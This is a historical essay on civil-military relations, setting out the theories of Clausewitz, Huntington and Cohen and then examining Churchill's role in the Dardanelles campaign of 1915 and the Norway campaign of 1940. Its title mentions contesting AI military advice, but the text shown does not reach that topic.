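# Civilian overreach in war: Hitler, Stalin, Churchill and Johnson, and what their cases imply for contesting AI military advice

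## Who decides in war, and what counts as overreach

Civilian overreach in war occurs when a political leader overrides a military commander on matters the leader is badly placed to decide. Historians and soldiers have accused Adolf Hitler of it for forbidding retreats on the Eastern Front, Joseph Stalin for holding on to Kiev in 1941, Winston Churchill for the Dardanelles expedition of 1915 and Lyndon Johnson for picking bombing targets in North Vietnam from the White House. Some of these charges are better supported than others. The subject belongs to the study of civil-military relations, which covers how states control their armed forces and how political leaders and commanders divide wartime decisions.

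A political leader answers for the whole war, including its purpose, the lives and money it takes, and the peace that follows. Commanders know how to move an army and what it can do when it arrives. The difficulty this creates is old. In 168 BC the consul Lucius Aemilius, about to leave for a war in Macedonia, told the Roman Senate that anyone with advice should come with him, and offered to pay for the horse and the tent. He told everyone else to stop trying to "steer the ship from on shore". The American scholar Eliot Cohen, who quotes the speech in *Supreme Command* (2002), adds that an unusually large number of senators accepted the offer.

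Either political leaders or their military advisers can be wrong. Between 1967 and 1973, Israel's political leaders accepted their military advisers' low estimate of what the Arab states could do. Cohen, in the article *Supreme Command in the 21st Century* (2002), blames that acceptance for the disaster that followed. Taking military advice without serious questioning, as these leaders did, is deference. An override is a political leader's decision that goes against the advice of the responsible commanders. It is not necessarily overreach, since the leader may have good grounds for it, or the matter may be one that only a political leader can settle.

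### The case for policy

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought revolutionary France and Napoleon, made the classic argument for putting political leaders above military commanders. He wrote in *On War* that war continues the political dealings between states, with other means added, and that it has "a grammar of its own, but its logic is not peculiar to itself".

Clausewitz began with the things that shape a war: each side's strength and allies, and the character of the peoples and their governments. He considered all of these political. A war plan also needs a single point of view, because nobody can draw one up as a soldier, an administrator and a politician by turns. Policy provides that point of view because it is how a community reconciles all its interests. Finally, policy started the war, and the war is its instrument. He concluded that it is irrational for a government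 to ask soldiers for a purely military opinion on what it ought to do. He thought that people who complain that politics has damaged a war usually mean that the policy itself was bad.

The argument applies only when policy represents the interests of the whole community. Clausewitz assumed that it does, and he expressly set aside rulers who act from vanity or private ambition. Anyone who uses *On War* to defend Hitler's habit of overruling his generals has to address that exclusion.

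Clausewitz also allowed that a government with a sensible aim can do harm in one way, by expecting military means to produce an effect that they cannot, like a person who speaks a foreign language badly and says something he did not intend. He thought this had happened "times without end", so a government must know something about war. He thought a war minister needed strength of character and a superior mind first, and did not have to be a soldier because others could supply the knowledge. He thought it best to make the commander-in-chief a member of the cabinet, though he admitted that this only worked when the cabinet sat close to the fighting.

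### The case for a free hand

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a very different rule. He asked how a democracy could keep a large standing army that was good at war and stayed out of politics. His answer was objective control, in which politicians set the aims and leave a professional military free to handle military matters. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks, 2020) describes the exchange between civilians and officers as essentially transactional: civilians state their objectives, officers offer military options, and then the officers plan and run the operations.

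Huntington thought this division of labour kept the army obedient. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* presents it as a bargain in which civilians grant officers autonomy in military affairs, and the officers stand ready to serve any government that holds power legitimately. On this view, officers' professionalism keeps them neutral, and civilian meddling weakens it.

Huntington's model has much in its favor. A leader who states an aim and then stands back gets the full benefit of the officers' training, and afterwards everyone knows who was responsible for what. But the model depends on a line between political and military matters that both sides can see, and Brooks argues that many conflicts have no such line. She also objects to the model's effect on advice, since Huntington wanted officers to keep political considerations out of their analysis altogether. In 2009, while President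 Barack Obama was reviewing the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal pressed for a full counterinsurgency campaign and more troops. Ten years later McChrystal explained that the war had been the civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops to reach his operational objectives. His request may have been correct on those terms, but Obama's overarching goal was to stop foreign terrorists from attacking the United States, and by Brooks's account the military leaders paid little attention to other ways of doing that.

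Huntington remains influential nonetheless. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), Army officers still take from him the belief that they should have complete independence once fighting starts. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that his book has also shaped military professionalism in Australia.

### Cohen's unequal dialogue

Cohen studied under Huntington at Harvard, and *Supreme Command* attacks what Cohen calls the "normal" theory of civil-military relations. He explains the theory by comparing the officer to a surgeon. A patient may refuse an operation, choose the surgeon and perhaps choose among surgical options, but should not select the scalpel. Cohen argues that the great war leaders succeeded because they intervened in the details this theory leaves to officers.

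He examines four of them. Abraham Lincoln replaced generals until he found Ulysses S. Grant, who understood the American Civil War as he did. Georges Clemenceau, who became premier of France in November 1917 at the age of 76, spent about one day a week at the front talking to officers and men. Churchill questioned his military chiefs relentlessly throughout the Second World War. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, made his commanders turn an underground force into a conventional army during the 1948 war.

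Cohen argues that they all had an unequal dialogue with their commanders. Both sides speak bluntly in private, but the leader has the final say, and the officers obey once the decision is made. The leader relies mainly on probing, or questioning commanders about their assumptions, alternatives and evidence without taking the decision from them.

Cohen's reasons for this apply even to leaders who are not geniuses. Small military details can matter politically. Speeding up Atlantic convoys by two knots made the ships in them safer but exposed the slower ships left out, at a time when Britain's survival depended on its cargoes. Generals also disagree with one another, often vehemently, and the stakes can be too high for a government simply to trust the most senior officer. Finally, armies promote people in peacetime who may turn out to be unfit for high command in war, and a leader can find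 out which ones only by arguing with them.

Cohen makes a strong case for questioning commanders but a fairly weak one for overruling them. In his article he writes that the great democratic war leaders "rarely issued direct orders or overruled" their subordinates. According to a review essay in the Claremont Review of Books, he concedes that a politician who tries to dictate military action is almost always being foolish. He also chose only four leaders, all of them winners, so it is hard to establish that their questioning caused the victories.

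### Five acts that people call interference

Part of the quarrel comes from the word "interference", which covers at least five different things a leader can do.

The mildest is questioning. Parker (2002), in *Fighting Men*, describes how Lincoln did this. He consulted junior officers and retired generals, spent the first week of August 1864 briefing Grant in Washington, and sent Charles Dana, a former newspaper editor, to report on the morale and command of selected armies. Then he kept sending his generals questions and suggestions. The decision formally stayed with them, but a general who gets the same question from the president several times may well take it as an order.

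A leader can also veto one part of a plan without putting anything in its place. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy forbade a second air strike on Cuba's small air force, just before Cuban exiles working with the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs. The aircraft that had survived the first strike attacked the invaders (Matthews, 1998, *The Political-Military Rivalry for Operational Control in U.S. Military Actions*).

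A leader who sets limits, by contrast, rules out certain places or weapons and leaves commanders to plan within what remains. President Harry Truman kept the Korean War confined to Korea. General Douglas MacArthur wanted to extend it to mainland China and even use nuclear weapons, and when he seemed ready to take the dispute to the public, Truman dismissed him. The Globalist treats this as a proper use of presidential authority, though the same article otherwise argues that politicians should stay well away from tactics.

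Sometimes military leaders disagree, and the civilian leader has to choose between their plans. During the First World War, Clemenceau had to decide between his two senior generals, Ferdinand Foch and Philippe Pétain, who disagreed about how the French army should conduct its defence. Another reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books adds that they also differed over whether the main effort should be in Flanders or in Lorraine. Huntington's rule is not much help in such cases, since there is no single military judgement to respect.

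The last act is commanding details. As Saigon fell in April 1975, the White House ran the helicopter evacuation of the American embassy from Washington, and one message authorised "19 helicopters and no more". President Gerald Ford then cancelled all further flights except for Americans. About 420 people whom the Americans had promised to take out were still waiting in the compound. Six more flights would have carried them, and the helicopters were available. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, had directed the evacuation in Ford's name, and he said twenty years later that he had only just learned of the people left behind. Matthews, a retired army colonel, concludes that only a professional on the spot can judge such a situation in time. He seems right in this case, because the men rationing the helicopters did not know how many people were waiting.

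A leader who only questions commanders does not override them. Choosing between plans means accepting one general's advice and rejecting another's. A veto, a limit or a detailed order is an override if the responsible commanders advised otherwise, and it is overreach only if the leader was also in a poor position to judge.

### Strategy, operations and tactics

How well placed a leader is to make a military decision depends a good deal on the level of the decision. Military Strategy Magazine quotes Clausewitz's definition of tactics as the use of armed forces in battle and strategy as the use of battles to achieve the purpose of the war. Later soldiers added operations, the planning and conduct of whole campaigns, between the two. Whether a country should fight for a distant city at all is a strategic question. Which armies go there and when they pull back are operational questions, and how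 a battalion holds a street is a tactical one.

Clausewitz thought politics had less influence on the smaller details of war. He wrote that nobody posts sentries or sends out patrols for political reasons, though politics matters greatly to the plan of a war or a campaign and often even to that of a battle. Cohen thinks political concerns can extend further into the details, as his convoy example shows. In practice their views are similar, because Cohen wants leaders to be free to look into any detail that might turn out to matter, not to manage every one.

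An override can make political sense and still do tactical damage. Kennedy vetoed a second air strike at the Bay of Pigs because it would have made the American part in the landing harder to hide, but the veto left the exiles under air attack. This is close to Clausewitz's comparison with the person speaking an unfamiliar language, because Kennedy still expected the landing to work after he had removed one of the things it needed. Either cancelling the landing or supporting it properly would have been more consistent.

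The invasion of Iraq in 2003 went wrong in the other direction. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, pushed his commanders towards a quick attack with a ground force roughly two-fifths the size of the US force in the 1991 Gulf War. Some critics warned that a force this small could not hold the country afterwards. Baghdad fell faster than expected, and Cohen wrote that same year that the planning had followed the model of the unequal dialogue. By 2005, with Iraq in a much worse state, he had admitted that he did not foresee how incompetently the United States would handle the occupation, or that its civilian and military leaders would treat it as secondary to the invasion. Rumsfeld had probed hard, but mostly about how to reach Baghdad. Cohen's method depends on the leader asking about the right thing, and a leader can follow it without doing so.

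### Comparing the cases

"Civilian" is an awkward word for Hitler and Stalin, two of the leaders most often accused of overreach. Both were dictators who also held military command, so their orders to the army were formally military orders. They were civilians only in the sense that they were political leaders overruling professional soldiers. Their dictatorship also matters for Cohen's argument, because his four leaders all worked under legislatures and a more or less free press, and could lose office by constitutional means. Their generals could argue with them without fearing for their safety. A Soviet general who contradicted Stalin could be less sure of his, which made it harder to have an unequal dialogue, since both people must be willing to talk.

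Such different cases can be compared by asking three questions. The first is which commanders advised what, since a leader who rejects one general's advice may be following another's. The second is what the leader changed, since leaders sometimes get the blame or credit for decisions their staffs had already reached. The third is what would probably have happened if the leader had decided differently. This counterfactual question is usually the hardest to answer.

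The first two are fairly easy at the Bay of Pigs. The plan included a second air strike, and Kennedy stopped it. Matthews reports that military leaders believed the cuts in air support had doomed the invasion. They may have been right that it needed the strike to succeed, but even with every Cuban aircraft destroyed, the exiles would have had to defeat Fidel Castro's much larger army on the ground.

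## Churchill and the Dardanelles, 1915

For more than a century, critics have accused Winston Churchill of overruling his admirals to attack the Dardanelles. In 1915 he was First Lord of the Admiralty, the civilian minister who answered to the Cabinet and Parliament for the Royal Navy. The navy's professional head was the First Sea Lord, Admiral Lord Fisher, who had returned to the post a few months earlier. Fisher and the naval staff gave the fleet its orders, so Churchill had to win Fisher over to any operation he wanted. Churchill told the House of Commons in March 1917 that "the First Sea Lord moves the Fleet," according to Hansard, the official record of its debates.

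Questions that involved both the army and the navy went to the War Council, a small group of ministers under the prime minister, H. H. Asquith. They included Churchill, David Lloyd George, who was Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Lord Kitchener, the Secretary of State for War. Two admirals, Fisher and Sir Arthur Wilson, attended as expert advisers. Kitchener was also the most famous soldier in the country. Most of the army's best staff officers had gone to France when the war began, and he acted as his own chief of staff. His colleagues deferred to him on what the army could spare.

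The Dardanelles are a narrow strait, about 61 kilometres long, running from the Aegean past the Gallipoli peninsula to the Sea of Marmara. Constantinople, then the Turkish capital, lies at the far end of that sea. Turkey had joined Germany's side in the autumn of 1914. British ministers hoped that a fleet off Constantinople would knock Turkey out of the war, reopen the sea route to Russia and bring in the neutral Balkan states. A British squadron had got through the strait in 1807. Curt Zoller notes in a review of the official inquiry's report that the squadron lost little on the way in but suffered considerable losses when it left eleven days later, and that it faced no floating mines.

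C. F. Aspinall-Oglander, a staff officer at Gallipoli who later wrote the official *History of the Great War Military Operation Gallipoli* (1929), states that ministers, the War Office and the Admiralty had understood from the start that taking the Dardanelles was mainly a job for soldiers. The War Council discussed it in November 1914 and put it aside for lack of troops. Brucker (1995), in *The First Report of the Dardanelles Commission and the Miswriting of History*, suspects that Aspinall-Oglander was keen to direct criticism at the attack's original planners because he had helped plan the later fighting on land.

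### The telegrams to Carden

On 2 January 1915 Russia, under Turkish attack in the Caucasus, asked Britain for a demonstration against Turkey. Kitchener promised one but told Churchill that he had no men for it. The next day Fisher proposed a much larger operation, an immediate joint attack in which about 70,000 Indian and other troops, together with the armies of Greece and Bulgaria, both then neutral, would help the navy force the strait. Lockhart, in *Churchill's Silver Bullet*, a review of Tom Curran's book *The Grand Deception*, dates the disaster from Churchill's decision to take the naval part of Fisher's scheme and drop the rest.

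That same day Churchill telegraphed Vice-Admiral Sackville Carden, who commanded the British squadron in the eastern Mediterranean. He asked whether Carden thought it practicable to force the Dardanelles "by ships alone", and added that the importance of the result would justify severe loss (Churchill Archives Centre, 1915). Carden replied on 5 January that he did not think ships could rush the strait, but that a large number might force it by extended operations.

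Churchill's critics think he worded his telegram to Carden to get a yes. Lockhart remarks that admirals at sea do not send their ministers negative replies, and Curran considers Carden's answer about as non-committal as honour allowed. Bell (2017), a historian of Churchill's dealings with the navy, answers that Churchill's naval advisers had been rejecting his proposals for four months, so Churchill had no reason to expect a deferential yes. Carden later testified that he took the telegram as an inquiry. He could tell that Churchill wanted the operation to go ahead if it was possible, but he denied that this had limited his freedom to answer. The wording did put pressure on him, but when the Admiralty asked for details, he sent a full plan on 11 January, which was more than he needed to do to be polite.

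Carden proposed to work up the strait in stages, destroying the outer forts first and then the defences further in. Churchill sent the plan to the naval staff and to Admiral Sir Henry Jackson, who was then advising the Admiralty. In a paper dated 5 January, Jackson had already predicted that a fleet trying to rush the strait would lose ships and might then be cut off in the Sea of Marmara, short of fuel and ammunition and unable to make the Turks surrender. On 15 January he reviewed Carden's slower method, generally agreed with it and recommended trying it. Much of the later dispute about what the admirals had thought comes from confusing these two papers.

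In mid-January, Churchill told Carden that the Admiralty meant to entrust the operation to him. Carden was to reduce the forts piecemeal, "as the Germans did at Antwerp", according to the copy of the message in Charles Bean's *Diaries* (1914–15). The comparison was poor, because the Germans had attacked Antwerp with an army.

### The War Council, 13 and 28 January

Churchill presented the plan to the War Council on 13 January, near the end of an all-day meeting. Maurice Hankey, the secretary, recalled that everyone's tiredness vanished when Churchill began to speak. The ministers had spent hours discussing the stalemate in France, and he was proposing an offensive that would need only old battleships. Kitchener thought it worth trying, since the navy could break off the bombardment if it failed. Fisher did not speak during the discussion, and nobody asked for his opinion.

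The council instructed the Admiralty to prepare an expedition to "bombard and take the Gallipoli Peninsula, with Constantinople as its objective". It did not explain how ships were to take a peninsula. Asquith later defended the decision as provisional, with a fortnight set aside for experts to examine it. During that fortnight, the French naval ministry reviewed the plan and called it prudent and far-sighted.

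By the morning of 28 January Fisher disliked the operation, and he told Asquith and Churchill so privately before the council met. He wanted the ships for a different offensive, nearer Germany, but did not claim that the Dardanelles attack would fail. Kitchener tried to persuade him, and Churchill saw him alone between the morning and evening sessions. Fisher then agreed to carry out the attack, and the council approved it. He told the inquiry in 1916 that Churchill was "absolutely right" to say Fisher had agreed, and that he had undertaken the attack unreservedly.

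Churchill put some pressure on Fisher, his chief adviser, and had the support of Asquith, the prime minister, and Kitchener, the country's leading soldier. But he persuaded Fisher rather than overriding him. By Churchill's account, if Fisher had refused, he would have gone back to the council and reported that the Admiralty could not do it, and Asquith would have had to find a new First Sea Lord or drop the plan.

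### The attack of 18 March

The bombardment began on 19 February and at first went well. The outer forts fell silent, though the historian Robin Prior, reviewing the inquiry's reports in the London Review of Books, wrote that marines with explosives had done more of the damage than the ships' guns. Inside the strait, the Turks' minefields, inner forts and mobile howitzers protected one another. The mines kept the battleships away from the forts, and the howitzers fired on the trawlers that were trying to sweep the mines. The ships' guns fired on too flat a path to hit the howitzers, which were hidden behind hills. Turkish troops had also arrived on the peninsula by then, so the marines could not be landed again.

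On 24 February Churchill reminded Carden, in a telegram that Bean also copied, that he was to force the strait without military assistance, apart from small parties of marines. The army would come afterwards to "reap the fruits". By 11 March Jackson was less sure, and wrote in a minute to Churchill and Fisher that concealed howitzers were greatly slowing the operation, that ample troops were now ready, and that it was time to use them. Churchill read this minute to the Commons in 1917 as evidence that Jackson had backed the operation all along. But in it Jackson had also advised against relying on ships alone, a week before the main attack.

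Carden fell ill, and Vice-Admiral John de Robeck replaced him on 17 March. Churchill asked de Robeck whether he independently judged the plan wise and practicable, and told him not to hesitate to say so if he did not. De Robeck replied that he fully agreed with it. He attacked the next day with sixteen British and French battleships.

Within a few hours most of the Turkish guns had stopped firing. But the Turks had laid a new line of mines on 8 March, and the Allied airmen had missed it. At 1.54 in the afternoon the French battleship *Bouvet* struck a mine and sank within minutes, killing almost all of her crew of about 640. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, the *Inflexible* hit a mine at four o'clock, and the *Irresistible* and the *Ocean* hit mines within the next two hours. De Robeck broke off the attack because he thought the Turks might be floating mines down the channel, according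 to the Naval Historical Review. The *Irresistible* and the *Ocean* sank before anyone could salvage them. About 700 men had died, a third of the Allied battleships were sunk or out of action, and the sweepers had cleared no mines.

Churchill wanted to resume the naval attack at once. Secret intelligence had led him to believe that the forts had almost run out of ammunition. De Robeck at first seemed willing to continue, but by 23 March he and General Sir Ian Hamilton, whom Kitchener had sent out to command the troops, had decided to wait for the army. Fisher said he would not press an admiral on the spot to attack against his own judgement. Churchill gave way, though he still thought they were wrong.

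This was Churchill's clearest chance in the affair to override his professional advisers, and he did not take it. He maintained for years afterwards that one more attack would have won. The inquiry accepted the reports of an ammunition shortage as well founded, but Bell, writing a century later, concludes that the guns were never in danger of running out. Whether or not they were, mines had done most of the damage on 18 March, and the mines were still in place.

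### The landings and Fisher's resignation

The argument for trying the naval attack had been that Britain could call it off with little loss, but by March that had become much harder. Churchill had announced the bombardment to the press with some fanfare, and on 22 February *The Times* declared that Britain must now carry it through whatever happened. Lloyd George was furious because he thought the announcement had made withdrawal impossible. Kitchener, who had said in January that the ships could simply leave, now feared that a retreat would damage British prestige in the East, so he decided to send in the army.

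On 16 February 1915 the War Council agreed to send troops to the Dardanelles area, including the 29th Division, made up of regular soldiers. Kitchener cancelled the division's orders four days later because he was worried about the Western Front, and he did not release it until 10 March. Asquith thought time was all-important and urged him to send it, but would not overrule him. In January Kitchener had estimated that taking the Gallipoli peninsula would need 150,000 men. About 75,000 landed, and no minister asked why a smaller force would now be enough.

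The full War Council did not meet between 19 March and 14 May. Asquith pointed out that the Cabinet met thirteen times in that period and discussed the Dardanelles at eleven of those meetings. Curran also identifies a meeting on 6 April that earlier historians had missed, which only Asquith, Churchill, Kitchener and Hankey attended. At the Cabinet the next day someone asked who had authorised the landings, and Churchill offered to take full responsibility.

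British troops landed at the southern tip of the peninsula on 25 April, and Australians and New Zealanders about halfway up its western side. They won beachheads with heavy casualties, but the Turks held the high ground and the attackers could not get far inland. A second major attempt in August also failed, and the last troops left in January 1916. Brucker puts British, French and Dominion casualties at about 250,000, following Robert Rhodes James's standard history. Paul Addison, in History Today's *Revisiting the Dardanelles Disaster*, gives 132,000 killed or injured. Sickness probably accounts for most of the difference, since the higher totals include men evacuated because of illness. By comparison, Churchill counted about 350 British naval casualties in the operation up to 23 March.

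Fisher resigned in mid-May. According to Churchill, their real differences began when de Robeck changed his mind in March. These differences grew as the campaign needed more ships. Fisher's resignation helped to bring down Asquith's Liberal government. The Conservatives, who joined the new coalition, wanted Churchill out of the Admiralty, and he lost his post there. Jackson replaced Fisher as First Sea Lord.

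### What the admirals told the Dardanelles Commission

Parliament set up a commission of inquiry in 1916, which questioned thirty-five witnesses between September and December about how the Dardanelles campaign began. Bell read the transcripts and found that most of the admirals did not blame Churchill, though by then they had strong reasons to.

Vice-Admiral Sir Henry Oliver, the chief of the naval staff, accepted a share of the responsibility. He said he would have put his disagreement on record if he had thought the plan highly imprudent. Commodore Charles de Bartolomé, Churchill's naval secretary, would have preferred a joint operation with the army but had favoured the gradual bombardment as long as the navy could stop if it failed. Wilson called himself "moderately adverse". He had wanted the ships for an attack on the German or Belgian coast, but thought the plan might succeed and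 that the risk was small if the fleet was ready to give up.

Fisher was sure that he alone had opposed the operation, but he admitted that after making his dislike known he "more or less left it alone". When a commissioner asked whether he had objected to trying the experiment, he said no. He had expected to lose ships and wanted to lose them somewhere more important.

Only Jackson's evidence seriously hurt Churchill. He testified that he had always opposed forcing the strait without an army, and he called trying it with the fleet alone "a mad thing to do". But he had recommended Carden's plan in his paper of 15 January. Questioning showed that he was not distinguishing that plan from a rush. Oliver, who worked in a nearby room and saw all Jackson's papers, thought Jackson had been in favour.

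Fisher's evidence is somewhat suspect because he and Churchill had reconciled by 1916 and agreed beforehand what each would say. But the case for Churchill does not depend on Fisher. Jackson's paper dates from January 1915, before there was a failure to explain, and Oliver drew up the fleet's orders himself.

Fisher and Wilson attended the War Council, but neither told it of his doubts. They explained to the commission that nobody had asked them. Fisher added that the ministers knew his opinion anyway, and Churchill could name several who did. These ministers knew that Fisher preferred another theatre. Lloyd George knew that Fisher had an objection, but believed that someone had since dealt with it. The council as a whole never heard that Bartolomé would rather have waited for the army, or how much the other advisers' support depended on being able to stop the attack.

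### The Commission's verdict

The commission published its first report in March 1917. It found that no member of the naval staff had dissented from bombarding the outer forts, but that their agreement "was not apparently very cordial". It criticised Churchill for relying on "a certain amount of half-hearted and hesitating expert opinion" when he urged the War Council to attack, and for not making sure that the council heard his advisers' views. Bell thinks this misdescribed the evidence. "Half-hearted" is a poor description of what most of the admirals had said. They did support the attack, but only as an experiment that the navy could abandon at any stage.

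Most of the commissioners also blamed the advisers. They thought an admiral who considered the plan unworkable should have told the council whether or not anyone asked him. Andrew Fisher, an Australian politician unrelated to Admiral Fisher, disagreed and believed that advisers should speak only when ministers invited them to. Sir Thomas Mackenzie implied that the advisers' silence was Churchill's fault. Walter Roch, a Liberal MP, wrote that Churchill had failed to put his advisers' opinions fully before the council because his own opinion was so strong.

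Andrew Fisher's rule protects the minister's authority, but it works only if ministers know what to ask. Asquith told the Commons that he had never known experts to be at all reluctant to give their opinions, whether invited to or not, but his own meeting of 13 January is a fairly good counterexample.

The commissioners thought civilians should have challenged Kitchener more, and blamed the War Council for accepting his word in January that he had no troops to spare. Asquith replied that it would have been highly presumptuous for laymen to overrule Kitchener on a purely military question. Churchill noticed the commission's inconsistency and told the Commons that, on its principle, "you must always overrule an expert when he is wrong".

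He was being sarcastic, but he had found a weakness in the report. The ministers who supposedly overrode naval advice deferred to Kitchener on how many troops to send and then on when they should sail. Those two decisions shaped the land campaign at least as much as anything Churchill did to the admirals.

The commission's report is shaky evidence. Kitchener and his secretary had drowned in June 1916, before the commission sat. The Foreign Office withheld documents, the government cut passages before publication, and nobody outside the commission could read the testimony behind its conclusions. Brucker complains that historians quoted the report for decades without mentioning any of this. They also repeated its criticism of individuals but passed over its criticism of how the government ran the war.

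Churchill complained more specifically that the report had quoted only part of Bartolomé's evidence. It quoted him as saying that the admirals agreed only on the understanding that there would be no "forcing" of the Dardanelles, but left out his next answer, in which he explained that by "forcing" he meant a deliberate rush. James Clyde, one of the commissioners, replied that the commission had chosen the passages it thought fairest, and that it had already heard all of Churchill's arguments and found them insufficient.

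### Churchill, Curran, Bell and Prior

In the second volume of *The World Crisis* (1923), Churchill wrote that the admirals were "all united and agreed to press on" during the naval attack, that other people's delays had wasted the attack, and that success could have shortened the war. His account is brilliant advocacy but not always accurate. He described reading out Carden's first reply at a War Council meeting on 5 January, but no such meeting took place. Some historians think he confused it with the meeting of 13 January, while Curran calls the story "pure fabrication".

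In *The Grand Deception*, Curran argues that Churchill deceived the government about his advisers' views, and that they had firmly opposed a purely naval attack from the start. His best evidence comes from Hankey, who wrote that every officer in the Admiralty "from Lord Fisher downwards" believed the navy could not take the Dardanelles without troops, while Churchill "still professes" to think it could. Hankey knew these men and wrote this before the operation failed, which makes it better evidence than anything they told the commission. However, the word "still" suggests that he wrote it after the January discussions, and Bell claims a consensus only for the first two weeks of that month. Hankey and Bell could both be right if the admirals lost confidence over the following weeks. Churchill would then be guilty of not passing on their growing doubts, which is serious, but less so than inventing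 their consent.

Lockhart broadly accepts Curran's case but thinks Asquith and his colleagues wanted to be deceived, which weakens the case a little. By January 1915 they were desperate for an alternative to the Western Front.

Bell's *Churchill and the Dardanelles* (2017) divides the blame among Churchill, Asquith, Kitchener, Fisher, some of the naval staff and the admirals at the strait, but mainly criticizes how loosely Asquith's government coordinated the army and the navy. This view fits the evidence best. Churchill was overconfident and slow to hear doubts, but Asquith could have corrected for that by questioning Fisher in front of the council or asking Kitchener why 75,000 men would now be enough. Churchill may have learned this himself, since as prime minister in the Second World War he seldom overruled his chiefs of staff.

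Churchill also argued that better consultation would have changed nothing. He said a joint staff would have asked for at least 100,000 men, the generals would have refused to release them from France, and after ten days everyone would have returned to the idea of a naval attack. He was probably right about the generals. But the council could then have decided to do nothing, or to bombard the outer forts and leave.

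Prior goes further than any of them, calling the attack on Turkey part of a "hare-brained strategy" in his *London Review of Books* article and doubting that victory would have been worth much. A few old battleships off Constantinople might not have made Turkey surrender, the Allies had no great stock of weapons to send Russia in 1915, and the Balkan states were too weak and too hostile to one another to defeat Austria-Hungary. If he is right, sending the 29th Division three weeks earlier would not have made the plan succeed, and the most useful advice Fisher could have given the War Council in January was to not attack at all.

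## Churchill and the Norway campaign, 1940

Churchill returned to the Admiralty as First Lord on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war on Germany. Seven months later he played a leading part in another failed expedition. German troops landed in Norway on 9 April 1940, and British, French and Polish forces spent two months trying to push them out. A reviewer in The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* (2018) calls Churchill "the fiasco's architect".

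Norway mattered because of Swedish iron ore. Germany imported about 22 million tons of ore in 1938, according to the British official history, *The Campaign in Norway* (Derry, 1952). Nine million tons came from Sweden, and the Allied blockade had since cut off another 9.5 million. Much of the Swedish ore went down the Baltic from Luleå. Ice closed that port from about December to April, so in winter trains took the ore to Narvik, an ice-free port in northern Norway. Ships carried it south from there through the Leads, a sheltered route along the coast in neutral Norwegian waters.

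The Ministry of Economic Warfare advised that Germany could not wage active war for more than a year without Swedish iron ore. Closing only the Narvik route would do far less. The ministry estimated that this would deprive Germany of a million tons over four winter months.

Churchill asked the Cabinet for leave to mine the Leads within a month of the outbreak of war, and asked again in December. The Cabinet held back because Norway was neutral. By February, Derry writes, the Allies had a bigger plan, which was to land at Narvik on the way to help Finland against the Soviet Union and take control of the Swedish orefields as they passed. The Chiefs of Staff called this the "first and best chance of wresting the initiative". Finland made peace in March, before anyone sailed, and the Allies returned to Churchill's plan to mine the Leads, with troops standing by to occupy Narvik and other Norwegian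 ports if the Germans reacted.

Churchill did not overrule anyone over Norway. Ministers restrained him for six months, and the Chiefs of Staff wanted a larger operation than his. The plan's main flaw was that the troops had no aircraft and almost no artillery, because everyone, including the Chiefs, expected them to land in friendly ports.

In December 1939 Hitler ordered a study of an invasion of Norway, and on 2 April 1940 he set the date for 9 April. The British did not lay their mines until 8 April, so the mines did not cause the invasion, though Hitler had feared for months that Britain would get to Norway first.

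### The Admiralty takes over

On 7 April British aircraft sighted German warships steaming north. London had already received a report from Copenhagen that a German division in ten ships would land at Narvik the next day. The Admiralty passed it to Admiral Sir Charles Forbes, who commanded the Home Fleet, but commented that such reports were "of doubtful value". The Admiralty was more worried that the German heavy ships would break out into the Atlantic.

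On 8 April, four cruisers were at Rosyth, carrying troops bound for Bergen and Stavanger. The Admiralty ordered the cruisers to put the soldiers ashore, "even without their equipment", in the words of Churchill's memoirs, and join the fleet (Papers Past's *The Navy in Action*, a 1948 newspaper serialisation). Some of the equipment stayed on the ships and would take five days to replace, so half the British force for Norway temporarily could not move.

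Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the First Sea Lord, issued the order. Churchill wrote afterwards that the Admiralty had arranged these steps with Forbes, but Derry states that nobody consulted Forbes, who already had stronger forces than the Germans. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, seems not to have known either, since Sir Ian Jacob, an officer in the War Cabinet secretariat, noticed his surprise. The navy's political and professional heads acted together and bypassed everyone else, which is a different fault from a minister overruling his experts.

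Derry thinks the order wasted Britain's best chance of restoring the position on land. That may overrate the original plan. At best, the cruisers could have reached Bergen at about the same time as the Germans, and they would have landed lightly armed battalions with no air cover.

Earlier that morning the Admiralty had also called eight destroyers away from the Vestfjord, the approach to Narvik, to join the battle cruiser *Renown* further out. Ten German destroyers carrying 2,000 soldiers passed through the same waters that night. Derry counts four other Admiralty interventions in four days: it altered a sweep by Forbes's cruisers, cancelled an attack on German ships at Bergen, let a destroyer captain go into Narvik without reinforcements, and chose the cruiser for a second attempt there. He finds no sign that any of these orders produced a better result than the commanders at sea would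 have achieved.

The Admiralty did have reasons to intervene, because it sometimes had newer intelligence than the fleet and a flagship keeping radio silence could not send out new orders. But it did not reliably pass on what it knew. On 8 April a Polish submarine sank the German transport *Rio de Janeiro*, and the survivors told the Norwegians that they were on their way to "protect" Bergen. The Admiralty knew of the sinking by early afternoon, but Forbes did not hear of it until 10.55 that night.

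The naval historian Stephen Roskill blamed Churchill for much of this signalling, while his fellow naval historian Arthur Marder defended him. On Bergen, at least, Churchill agreed with Pound that the risk to the cruisers was excessive, and he cancelled the attack. Churchill later decided that the Admiralty had controlled Forbes too closely and should have confined itself to "sending him information".

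### Narvik or Trondheim

On 4 April Churchill had also become chairman of the Military Co-ordination Committee, a group of four ministers who discussed strategy with the Chiefs of Staff in attendance. None of the other three knew nearly as much about war as he did. The committee had no commander in Norway to rely on, because nobody was in charge of all three services there. The Chiefs of Staff met forty-three times in April, but they could not issue joint orders, and each mostly looked after his own service.

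Churchill soon asked Chamberlain to chair meetings on important business, and Chamberlain presided at nine of the ten held in the second half of April, but this did not solve the problem. Late that month, Churchill wrote to him that ten people had a voice in the Norwegian operations, yet Chamberlain alone was responsible for "the creation and direction of military policy" (Derry). Churchill was partly describing a gap in leadership that he had been filling himself.

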